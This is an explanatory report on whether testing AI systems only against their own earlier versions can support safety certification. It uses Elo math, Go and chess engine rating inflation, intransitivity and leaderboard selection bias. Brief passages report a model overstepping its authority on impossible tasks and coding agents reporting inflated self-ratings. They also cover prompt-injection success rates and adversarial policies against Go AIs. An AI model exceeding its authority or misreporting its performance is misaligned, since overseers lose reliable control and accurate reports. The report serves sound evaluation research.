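# Can an AI developer certify a system's safety by testing it only against its own versions?

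## What is an internal evaluation pool, and what would certification require?

An AI developer needs something to measure a new system against, and the most readily available option is usually one of its own older systems. Suppose a company has a program that plays the board game Go, and the new version wins 600 of 1,000 games against the previous one. The company now wants to release the program and describe it to customers as reliable. The 60% win rate is a valid result against the previous version, but it doesn't show that the program is reliable, because customers will mostly use it against opponents unlike the one it was tested on.

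An *evaluation pool* is the set of opponents, testers or judges against which someone measures a system. The Go company's pool has one member and is an *internal-only pool* because it contains only the company's own systems. It is also a *closed pool* if neither version has ever faced anyone from outside. A pool is usually both or neither, but two companies whose programs have only ever played each other share a closed pool that is not internal-only, and an internal-only pool stops being closed when one of its members enters a public tournament. An *outside opponent* is any player, tester or user that did not come from the developer's own line of systems.

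### Where the pool comes from

For game-playing programs, the pool is largely a by-product of training. In *self-play*, a system improves by playing against current or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how prominent the method has become in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards such as wins and losses. In the basic form of self-play, one copy of the system stays frozen while another learns to beat it, and then they swap roles. A well-known weakness of this approach is that the learner fits too closely to its current opponent and forgets how to beat earlier versions, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

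So developers save versions of the system at different moments in its training, called *checkpoints*. The system in training plays opponents from the whole archive, often facing the harder ones more frequently. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) worked with such an archive, the entire training history that comes with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

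Once the archive exists, testing against it takes little more than computer time. The games can run overnight, the developer can repeat them after every change, and no outsider sees the unreleased product. The opponents are always available and about the right strength. *Competing for pixels* (2024), a paper that applies self-play to image analysis, says self-play has the advantage in training that the opponent is always equally skilled and improves as the learner does. Evenly matched opponents also help with measurement, because winning every game shows that a program is better but not by how much. For a program stronger than any human, other versions of itself may be the only players that can give it a close game. The drawback is that the new version may have trained to beat these same opponents.

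Developers of language models compare versions in much the same way, though they seldom run matches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* reported that early users of the company's coding tool preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Techzine's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 available* reported that they did so about 70% of the time. Users judged the models, so the pool was not internal-only, but the new model was still compared with the company's previous one.

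### From a score to a rating

The usual way to turn match results into a measure of strength is the *Elo rating*, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. If A has rating rA and B has rating rB, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76.

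For the Go company, we work backwards from the score to the rating gap. If the expected score is 0.6, then 10^((rB − rA)/400) must equal 1/0.6 − 1, or about 0.667. The base-10 logarithm of 0.667 is −0.176, and 400 times that is −70, so the new version is about 70 points above the old one. With 1,000 games, the statistical uncertainty is modest. The 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%, or from about 49 to 92 points. If the company had scored the same 60% over only 100 games, the interval would have run from about 3 to 144 points, so a developer that reports the percentage without the number of games leaves out how precise the estimate is.

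Wang and colleagues provide a real case of this kind. They changed KataGo so that it could no longer pass its turn too early, and then wanted to know whether the change had made it a weaker player. A match between versions is the right way to answer that question. The altered version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when both played without looking ahead, and 461 of 1,000 when both looked ahead. By the formula, that puts it about 30 points behind, and Wang and colleagues judged it to be about as strong as the original.

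The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to both versions' ratings leaves every prediction the same, so a rating by itself has no meaning outside the pool that produced it.

### Three claims that one number might have to carry

The company might have any of three claims in mind when it points to its 60%.

It might mean that this version is better than the last. The match is strong, direct evidence of that, because two equal programs would almost never produce a 600–400 result by luck.

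It might mean that the program is strong against outsiders. The match can't show this unless something connects the pool to the outside world, because one version could score 60% against another whether both could beat any professional or both played like beginners. An *anchor*, meaning an opponent of independently known strength, would provide that connection, but the company's pool has none.

Or it might mean that the program will not fail badly against anyone. That is a claim about every possible opponent, including those nobody has built or met yet, while a list of wins, however long, covers only the opponents the program has played. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to what a customer probably understands by "reliable".

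Developers' announcements give plenty of evidence that new models improve on old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model in September 2026, describes an in-house test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has authority to act on. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer safety document for the same model, adds a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These differences are large, and there is no good reason to doubt that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks. But we can't tell from the comparison alone whether half as many flags as Sol is very few or still too many.

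### Average strength and worst-case reliability

Game theory has exact terms for the difference between doing well on average and never failing badly, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) uses the example of an opponent who, over 100 rounds, plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If those frequencies reflect the player's true habits, always answering with scissors wins 60% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average gain of 0.35 per round. Always answering with paper gains 0.10, and always answering with rock loses 0.45. Scissors is therefore the *best response*, meaning the strategy that does best against a particular fixed opponent.

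*Exploitability* is how much more a best response gains against a system than it would against perfect play. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff, where the value is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. The player who favours paper has a worst-case payoff of −0.35, so their exploitability is 0.35. A player who picks each option with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0, because no strategy beats them on average.

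If both players join a pool whose other members always play rock, the player who favours paper wins 60% of its games against them, draws 25% and loses 15%. With draws counted as half points, it scores 72.5%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 168 points over them. The perfectly random player scores 50% against the same opponents and has no lead. Anyone choosing by rating would pick the player who favours paper, even though an opponent could exploit it by playing scissors. The ratings don't reflect this weakness because the other members of the pool never play scissors.

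Average strength depends on who is in the pool and how often each member plays, while worst-case reliability depends on the most damaging opponent that could exist, inside the pool or not. The worst result against the pool can never be lower than the worst result against all possible opponents. Apart from sampling error, testing within the pool can therefore make a system look harder to exploit than it is, but not easier. In small games, a developer can avoid this bias by computing exploitability directly.

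Exploitability has its own defect, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, because it can give a strong program and a useless one the same score. A strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play is maximally exploitable, since the right opponent beats it every time, but so is a program that always resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how hard the winning strategy is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training an attacker needs to find it.

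A buyer's choice between the two measures should depend mostly on who picks the opponents. The average is a fair guide if opponents arrive more or less at random from a known population, as on a hobbyists' game server, but it is nearly irrelevant if someone can study the system before choosing how to play.

### What certification would require

As standards bodies use the term, the Go company cannot certify its own program. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. A developer's assurance about its own product is called a "declaration", a distinction that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces from the ISO/IEC 17000 standard. That usage is sensible, but it would answer this report's question by definition, because even a developer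 with flawless evidence could not certify its own system. In this report, *certification* therefore has a broader meaning: a warranted statement, made before release, that a system meets a stated standard in the conditions of its use. This definition leaves open whether the warrant needs outsiders.

Certification requires a standard that the system could fail, such as "loses fewer than five games in a hundred to any amateur" rather than "reliable." It must also specify the conditions of use, such as the board size, the time limit and who may play. There must be evidence that the system meets the standard in those conditions, and someone must be answerable if the certification turns out to be false.

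A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, has much the same parts. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts as objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. Its illustrative objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The Go company has evidence and could quickly write down a standard, but it does not yet have an argument that 600 wins over another version of its own system show how the system will perform against outside opponents.

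Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) would ask for more than better tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they write that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. If that carries over to AI, testing can provide only part of the case for safety, with or without outsiders. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

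Accountability is the easiest part of certification to provide. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration of conformity and so assumes responsibility for compliance, as the European Commission's *Article 47* sets out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that in most categories the provider does its own assessment first. Signing gives the provider a reason to be careful, but it doesn't improve the evidence.

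### Why games, and where safety differs

Much of the evidence about internal pools comes from games, because games have clear winners and a researcher can repeat a match a thousand times. Wang and colleagues also chose Go because every opponent is trying to win, so good average play ought to be a better guide to the worst case there than in most fields. If so, games are a favourable setting for a developer that tests only against its own systems.

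Safety testing has no such scoreboard, because someone has to decide what counts as a harmful answer, and that decision changes over time. OpenAI warns in the system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

The "opponents" also vary. Some are ordinary users whose intentions are hard to read, and others are attackers who try again after each refusal. The system card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page), up from 96.23%. That average is excellent, but if attempts were independent and the model had a 99.79% chance of resisting each one, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the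 true probability could be higher or lower. For another kind of attack, in which the attacker adapts during a conversation, OpenAI therefore reports a stricter measure that counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts.

A model may also face situations with no opponent, such as a task that cannot be done or a combination of tools that no tester thought of. These situations involve no opposing strategy to which one could compute a best response, and there is no complete list of them from which to draw a fair sample. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

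## What does a rating earned inside a closed pool measure?

A rating from a closed pool measures how much stronger or weaker a system is than the pool's other members. Games inside the pool give no information about how strong the pool is as a whole.

Suppose the Go company has a rival. Each firm has built three versions of its program, and the two firms' programs have never played each other. Both firms give their first version a rating of 0. The company's versions are rated 0, 70 and 140, and the rival's 0, 200 and 400. The 260-point gap between the newest programs doesn't show which is stronger, because the rival may have started with a program that played almost at random, while the company's first version already played like a decent amateur. As with any Elo ratings, adding 500 points to all three of the rival's would not change any prediction about games between its own programs. Statisticians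 call such an offset *unidentified*, because the data fit every value equally well.

The problem comes up even within one project. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learns by self-play, and its developers have trained it in several separate runs. *Where do I start?*, the project's FAQ page, warns that ratings from different runs are not comparable because the strength chart puts the first network at 0.

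### What a few linking games can settle

Only games between the pools can determine the offset between their rating scales. Suppose the company's newest version plays 20 games against the rival's first version and wins 12. A 60% score corresponds to a 70-point lead, which puts the rival's first version at 70 on the company's scale. The rival's newest version is then at 470, 330 points above the company's newest, and the Elo formula predicts that it would score 87% against the company's newest.

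How far to trust that prediction depends almost entirely on the 20 games. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, give the usual approximation for the standard error of a rating gap, where N is the number of games and s is the score:

standard error ≈ 400 / (ln 10 × √(N × s × (1 − s)))

For 20 games at 60%, the standard error is about 79 points. Suppose the rival has measured each gap between its own versions with 10,000 games, for an error of about 4 points per gap. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two internal gaps raise the total from 79.3 points to 79.5. The 95% interval for the difference between the two newest programs runs from about 174 to 486 points, which corresponds to an expected score between 73% and 94%.

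Every other comparison between the pools includes the same 79 points of error. Another million internal games would not reduce it, but 2,000 linking games would bring it down to about 8. Linking games also give the most precise estimate when the opponents are close in strength. If the company's version had won 19 of the 20, the standard error would have been 178 points, and if it had won all 20, the games would have given only a lower bound. All of this assumes that a single offset fits every pairing. That assumption would fail if one company's style were unusually effective against a particular version of the other's.

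### The prisoner with a rating of 2789

The US Chess Federation ran into the offset problem in the 1990s. Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in Virginia, organised rated tournaments for fellow inmates, many of whom he had taught to play. He played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over about five years, according to Grinberg's newsletter article *Killer Bloodgood* on the federation's forum. His rating peaked at 2789 in June 1996, which made him one of the highest-rated players in the country and put him in line for an invitation to the national championship.

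According to *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, his profile on a chess database, Bloodgood won over 91% of those games. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 91% is about 400 points above his average opponent. That record fits a 1700 player facing 1300s as well as it fits a 2700 player facing 2300s. The pool was not perfectly closed, because the prison let outside players into some of its tournaments, but those few games had little effect on his rating amid thousands against inmates. Virginia players who had faced Bloodgood told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700.

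In an Elo system, the winner of a game gains roughly the points that the loser gives up. Established players therefore can't create many new points by playing each other, so the points that raised the whole pool's ratings had to arrive with newcomers. Bloodgood's accusers alleged that inmates deliberately lost to new prisoners, giving them high starting ratings, and that Bloodgood then beat the new prisoners and took their points. He denied doing anything wrong and blamed the federation's system. Who was right hardly matters for measurement, because an honest 91% against the same inmates would have been just as poor a guide to how he would do elsewhere.

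The federation treated it partly as a problem of missing links between the prison pool and outside players. The Ratings Committee's motions in US Chess' *1996 advance agenda* would have kept prison members off the "Top 50" lists and, if a prison member later became a regular one, treated the old rating as provisional, as though it came from a single game. The second proposal is statistically sound because it keeps the prison rating as a first guess but gives it so little weight that a handful of outside games would override it. US Chess' *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*, a summary of that August's meetings, records that the federation stopped counting prison members' ratings for Top 50 lists and invitations.

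### Thirty-five points at a time

An AI developer's ratings can drift even if nobody throws games. The developer's pool is often a chain in which each version has played only the one before it. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program trained on volunteers' computers, worked this way. A new network that scored at least 55% against the current best replaced it.

By the Elo formula, a 55% score against the previous version is worth about 35 points. After 100 promotions, the chart shows a gain of about 3,500 points, regardless of how the program's results against outsiders have changed. Taken literally, that gain means the newest version should lose to the first in about one game in 500 million. Nobody could check that prediction, and none of the hundred matches behind it involved an outsider.

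The sum would be correct if every 55% score reflected an improvement that held against all opponents. But a network can also reach 55% by exploiting a habit of its immediate predecessor, and the 35 points it gains that way don't carry over to an opponent without the habit. A developer can check for this by testing the newest version against much older ones. If the sum is correct, the newest version should score 88% against the oldest after ten promotions. If it actually scores 70%, the gap is 147 points rather than 349.

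Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, describe an extreme case from training a version of Leela Zero on a 7×7 board. Each round of training produced at least one network that solidly beat the previous best, "as long as we dared keep the run going", even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks that were not consecutive, they easily found cycles of three or more networks in which each beat the next. A chart of successive promotions would have kept rising even as the networks repeated such a cycle. They thought the problem was mainly peculiar to the small board, but acknowledged some inflation on the full-size board too.

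Noise in the promotion test adds a further upward bias. In 2018 a forum user, chut, asked in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* why Leela Zero's rating had reached 12,000 when AlphaGo Master's was 4,700. Another member, jlt, worked out part of the answer. In a 400-game match, a candidate exactly as strong as the current best has about 1 chance in 39 of reaching the 55% needed for promotion by luck, and its rating is then recorded as 36 points higher. A candidate whose true score is 52% is only 14 points stronger, but it passes about one time in eight and then gains at least 35 points.

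Unlucky candidates don't offset this bias, because the project discards them instead of adding them to the chart with ratings that are too low. A developer could remove the bias with fairly little extra computing by playing a new match after each promotion and calculating the rating from the new games alone.

That would still leave random error, which builds up along a chain of matches. A 400-game match between equal players has a standard error of about 17 points, and 100 such matches in a row have a combined standard error of about 174 points. In a discussion among Leela Chess Zero's users, Ellis and MathAndreas (2018) complained about these margins of error, and MathAndreas proposed comparing every network with one fixed network of known strength.

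### An opponent that stood still

Leela Zero's followers already had such a network. Facebook's researchers had released a strong Go program of their own, called ELF, and by May 2018 volunteers were playing one frozen version of it against successive versions of Leela Zero. They then worked out ELF's rating from the result of each match, using Leela Zero's current rating as the reference. Uberdude, another member of the forum, posted the figures in chut's thread, and these are four of the matches:

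| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score in the match | ELF's rating on Leela Zero's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between May and the end of August, ELF's rating rose by 1,184 points although the program had not changed. Leela Zero's rose by 1,506 over the same period, so it closed the gap by only 322 points, about a fifth of the gain shown on its own chart. Uberdude had found the same proportion for the period up to July and concluded that the ratings were then inflated about fivefold. MathAndreas put the inflation for Leela Zero at about threefold. Vargo, who had first drawn attention to ELF's rise, objected to using the name Elo for a scale on which "one player can climb 900 points without gaining any strength".

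A network could even rate higher on the chart but do worse against ELF. On 29 July, ELF scored 72.5% against Leela Zero network 157. The next day it scored 79.5% against network 159, which was larger and rated 38 points higher on the chart. One pair of matches could be a fluke, but Uberdude also thought the larger networks were weaker at that point.

The fall in ELF's score from 93% to under 70% shows that Leela Zero really was improving. Morandin and colleagues, who included Leela Zero's creator, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, likewise wrote that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks had confirmed real progress. But the chart was wrong about how much Leela Zero had improved. Leela Chess Zero's developers similarly describe their own program's self-play rating as a general indicator of the "health" of a training run, and warn that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with games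 against other engines.

Members of the Go forum disagreed about the cause. moha thought it was mainly luck in the promotion matches. Bill Spight suspected that successive versions had improved at the things they were all good at but kept weaknesses that ELF could exploit. A developer that has only its own systems to test with can detect lucky promotions by repeating matches or by testing new versions against much older ones, but it can't detect a *shared blind spot*. This is a fault that a system and its testers have in common, so none of the developer's own programs exploit it.

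ELF was not a fully independent opponent, because by then Leela Zero's training data included some of ELF's self-play games. Those games may have helped Leela Zero catch up.

### A fixed panel

A new version may do well against a single fixed opponent for reasons that don't carry over to other opponents. For their 7×7 board, Morandin and colleagues therefore used a panel of 15 frozen networks of different strengths, taken from their first five training runs. Every network they wanted to rate played 100 games against each panel member. The resulting 15 winning rates also showed which opponents a network handled badly. They combined these rates into one score with a statistical method that gave the most weight to the strongest panel members and almost none to the weakest.

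A trick that works only against the previous version earns no credit against a panel. The panel also stays the same from one test to the next, so the rating scale can't stretch. But all 15 members were trained by the same method, on the same board, in the same project. A developer can use a panel like this to measure its own progress, but not to identify the offset between its pool and everyone else's.

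A year later the project moved to a 9×9 board. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) found the panel too hard for others to reproduce and returned to Elo ratings. This time they built a web of matches instead of a simple chain. It had about 1,000 networks, most of them from two separate training runs, and 13,000 pairings of 30 or more games each. Each promoted network played others up to 12 generations away. One in four also played 16 networks from a slowly changing panel, and one in three played its counterpart from the other run. The games between runs put both on one scale, as the linking games did for the two Go companies.

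Morandin and colleagues thought the ratings of the very last networks in the second run looked inflated, possibly because these networks had mostly played weaker ones. This would be a problem for a developer, which normally wants to release its newest system. The scale still started from a network that played at random. To show that the program was superhuman, the team arranged games against strong human players, including a professional, whom the program beat.

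### How to use an anchor badly

An anchor can fix the offset, but only if the developer uses it carefully. Acher and Jézéquel were able to observe this when they asked two coding agents (AI systems that write, run and test software on their own) to build chess programs in 17 programming languages, some of them very poorly suited to the task. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 34 programs and often estimated the programs' playing strength without being told how, usually by playing them against Stockfish, a very strong chess program that users can weaken to a chosen rating.

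Acher and Jézéquel then tested the programs again under uniform conditions, with much longer thinking times, against five opponents with independently calibrated ratings. By their count, 15 of the programs came with a rating script the agent had designed itself, and 11 of these scripts gave ratings 200 to 1,100 points too high. Their results for individual programs don't quite fit that count, because at least two of the scripts belonged to programs whose self-ratings were too low, but they show the same overall pattern. Of the 23 programs with both a self-rating and an outside rating, 15 had self-ratings that were between 217 and 1,078 points too high, and only four had self-ratings within 150 points of the outside rating.

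The worst case was a program written in assembly language, with a self-rating of 2481 and an outside rating of 1403. Against an opponent with an outside rating of 2481, the program would score about one point in 500 games.

These pools included an outside engine, Stockfish, so they were not closed, and the agents' errors must have come from how they used it. On the computer in question, Stockfish at its 2400 setting played at only about 2050. The agents also ran very fast games, often with 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favoured their simple programs. They typically played 10 to 30 games per opponent, and ten games leave a standard error of about 110 points even when the score is level.

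Playing too few games would make ratings erratic but would not by itself make them too high. The other two faults inflated them. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own procedures for 11 programs, nine of the new ratings came within 150 points of the original claims, but the new ratings still averaged 348 points above the outside ones. More games under the same conditions would mostly have made the agents' ratings more precise while leaving them too high.

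The more accurate agents used several anchors and played more games against each. One agent, which wrote its program in Rocq, a language for mathematical proofs, played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three settings (1320, 1500 and 1700) and relied most on the setting where the score was closest to even. It estimated a rating of 1500, and the outside test gave 1499. That agreement was partly luck, because the outside test had a margin of 171 points and a second method put the program at 1315. Another agent, which wrote its program in Rust, also used several settings with at least 100 games each. It deliberately published a cautious rating of 1879, and the outside rating was 1989.

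About a dozen of the study's programs either won or lost all their games against the outside panel, which gave only a bound on their strength. Acher and Jézéquel rated them by having the usable programs among the 34 play each other and fitting one statistical model to all the games. A developer with few outside results can use this method to get a meaningful rating for a program that has never had an informative match with an outsider, provided that some related programs have had one. The margins of error were wide for the weakest programs, at nearly 300 points for one written in the database language SQL.

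Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is an example of more careful practice. He trained a chess program entirely by self-play but measured it against Stockfish 13 with a fixed amount of search per move, for which published ratings exist. At each of five levels of thinking effort, his program played 100 games against each of two Stockfish settings, playing each of 50 openings once as White and once as Black. At the highest level, the games against the two settings gave ratings of 3,247 and 3,251, only four points apart.

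The two estimates agreed less well when the program searched only 100 positions per move. Its rating was 2,328 against one anchor and 2,456 against the other, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. The intervals accounted for chance in the game results but not for any mismatch between the anchors' published ratings. If Braun had used only one anchor, he would have had a precise rating and no sign of the discrepancy.

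### Open pools have their own distortions

Ratings from an open pool apply more widely, but they still depend on who plays in it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point to a chess program rated 2895 in fast online games against humans and 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. Both pools were open, but the ratings differed by almost 600 points. Ratings in large pools also drift over time. Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* (2026) describes how US Chess still steers its ratings back towards their levels in late 1997.

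Participants could influence the results on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo. Nearly every major developer's models compete there and the public judges them, so the pool is very open.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) nevertheless found a serious flaw. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also found, by testing on the real site, that entering multiple versions could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

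Every score contains some noise, so a company that publishes only the highest of ten scores is partly selecting for luck, as with Leela Zero's lucky promotions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That gain is all luck when the versions are identical, but some of it is legitimate when they differ, because the company has picked a better model.

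Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the study in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but they thanked the researchers for the feedback and announced plans to improve the site as a result of their discussions. Publishing how many versions each company tested and what every version scored would let readers estimate how much of a lead came from selection.

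## Why can a player that beats its whole pool lose to a weaker outsider?

Giving each player a single rating assumes that a higher-rated player beats every lower-rated one. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple counterexample. In a pool of nine programs that always play rock and one that always plays paper, the paper program wins every game and has the top rating. An outside program that always plays scissors would lose to the nine rock programs but beat the paper program every time.

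*Intransitivity* is the pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no single ranking fits the results. It also occurs between serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined results for seven versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and for Zen, another developer's Go program. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, and the policy version won practically all of its games against Zen. Yet Zen won 60% of its games against the value version.

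A developer that tested only those two versions of AlphaGo against each other would have rated the value version 147 points higher. But that version would have lost most of its games against Zen, a program the lower-rated version hardly ever lost to.

### What copies do to a rating

In a pool with one Rock, one Paper and one Scissors, each player beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three get the same rating, so the Elo formula predicts a 50% score for every pairing, although in each pairing the same player wins every time.

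If a second copy of Rock joins the pool, everyone plays everyone else, and the draw between the two Rocks counts as half a point each, then Paper scores 2/3, each Rock scores 1/2 and Scissors scores 1/3, though nobody's play has changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results put Paper about 92 points above Rock and Scissors about 92 points below it. The Elo formula predicts from that gap that Paper will beat Scissors in 74% of games, but Paper loses every game to Scissors.

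With 98 Rocks, one Paper and one Scissors, Paper's score rises to 99%. An archive of self-play checkpoints can resemble this pool, because it may hold hundreds of versions of one system that share many habits. A new version that learns to exploit one of those habits gains points against every checkpoint that has it. If it has no defense against a style that only two or three checkpoints use, its rating barely drops. How much each style counts toward the rating therefore depends partly on how often the developer happened to save a copy while the system was playing that way.

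Copies can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) takes a case where A beats B and B beats C, adds copies of B, and finds that Elo's prediction for A against C can go wrong. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and A scores 90% against C. Elo treats each 60% score as a gap of about 70 points, and adding the two gaps predicts that A will score only 69% against C. The more copies of B there are, the more the fitted ratings depend on the games against B, and the closer the prediction for A against C gets to 69%. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that Elo fails on some simple games that have no cycles.

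### Separating the ladder from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split any full table of results into a part that fits a ladder and a part that doesn't. The first step is to run the Elo formula backwards, as for the Go company's 60%, and turn each winning probability p into a rating gap:

gap of i over j = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Each player's ladder rating is the average of its gaps over all the players, counting a gap of zero against itself. The difference between two players' ladder ratings is the ladder part of their result, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. (Balduzzi and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the units.)

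Suppose A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 59% against A. The gaps are then 150, 150 and 60 points:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Ladder rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +150 | −60 | +30 |
| B | −150 | 0 | +150 | 0 |
| C | +60 | −150 | 0 | −30 |

The ladder part puts A 30 points above B and B 30 points above C. The remaining cyclic part adds 120 points in each pairing, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. The ladder ratings predict that A will score 59% against C, but it scores 41%. Ratings can reproduce every result exactly only if the gaps around each trio (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero, and here they add up to 360.

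To capture some of the cyclic part, Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two more numbers, u and v, and added the term u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j to the predicted gap of i over j. If we plot u and v as a point for each player, three players spaced evenly around a circle behave like rock, paper and scissors. They tested this extended rating on the eight Go programs:

| Pairing | Actual score of the first | Ordinary Elo | Extended Elo |
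|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Ordinary Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended version gets all three right. It could do this only because the data included Zen's games. Each player's two extra numbers are estimated from game results, so they can't help predict games against an opponent the pool has never played.

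Cycles also make ratings depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the gaps don't add up, long-run Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. In the example above, if A and C never meet, A comes first, 300 points above C. If B and C never meet, C comes first, and if A and B never meet, B does. Any of the three can therefore come first even though the winning probabilities stay the same. A developer that tests each version only against the one before has picked one such schedule, usually without thinking of it as a choice.

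### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy for duplicates is *Nash averaging*, which is based on a game where two managers each pick a player from the pool without knowing the other's pick. Each manager's payoff is the rating gap of their player over the other's. If one player beats all the rest, both managers should pick it. If there is a cycle, any fixed pick can be beaten, so the managers should choose at random, with probabilities the other cannot exploit. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a *Nash equilibrium*. There can be several, and Balduzzi and colleagues use the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. A player's Nash average is its average rating gap over players drawn with those probabilities.

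For A, B and C, the mixture is 5/12 A, 1/6 B and 5/12 C. Against it, A gains 150 × 1/6 = 25 points from meeting B and loses 60 × 5/12 = 25 points from meeting C, so it breaks even. B and C also break even, so all three have a Nash average of zero, which seems a fair description of a pool where each player loses to another.

Adding two more copies of B to the pool raises A's ladder rating from 30 to 78 and lowers C's from −30 to −78. A's predicted score against C therefore rises from 59% to 71%, but its true score is still 41%. In the Nash mixture, the three copies of B share the 1/6 weight that the single B had, and every player's Nash average stays at zero.

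Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the results change only slightly. Suppose A's score against C rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. A now beats everyone, so the mixture becomes A alone, and B's Nash average drops from about zero to −150 although none of B's own results changed. A developer would need a lot of games to be sure which side of 50% such a close matchup was on. The guarantee also covers only exact copies, which checkpoints seldom are.

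Duplicate tests cause the same problem as duplicate players, because a benchmark with many similar tasks favours players who are good at those tasks. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores of 20 players on 54 Atari games, a human tied for first with the best programs of the time.

For language models, the duplicates are often prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts that separate them. The researchers compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and then added copies of prompts on which that model had done badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rank had fallen a long way after 250 additions, but their equilibrium rating still placed it first after 500.

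In the breakdown of the ratings, the three top models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each gained most from comparisons with models of their own family. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers release a model partly because it compares well with their earlier or smaller ones. Selection of that kind would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the models date from 2024 and the judge was also a contestant.

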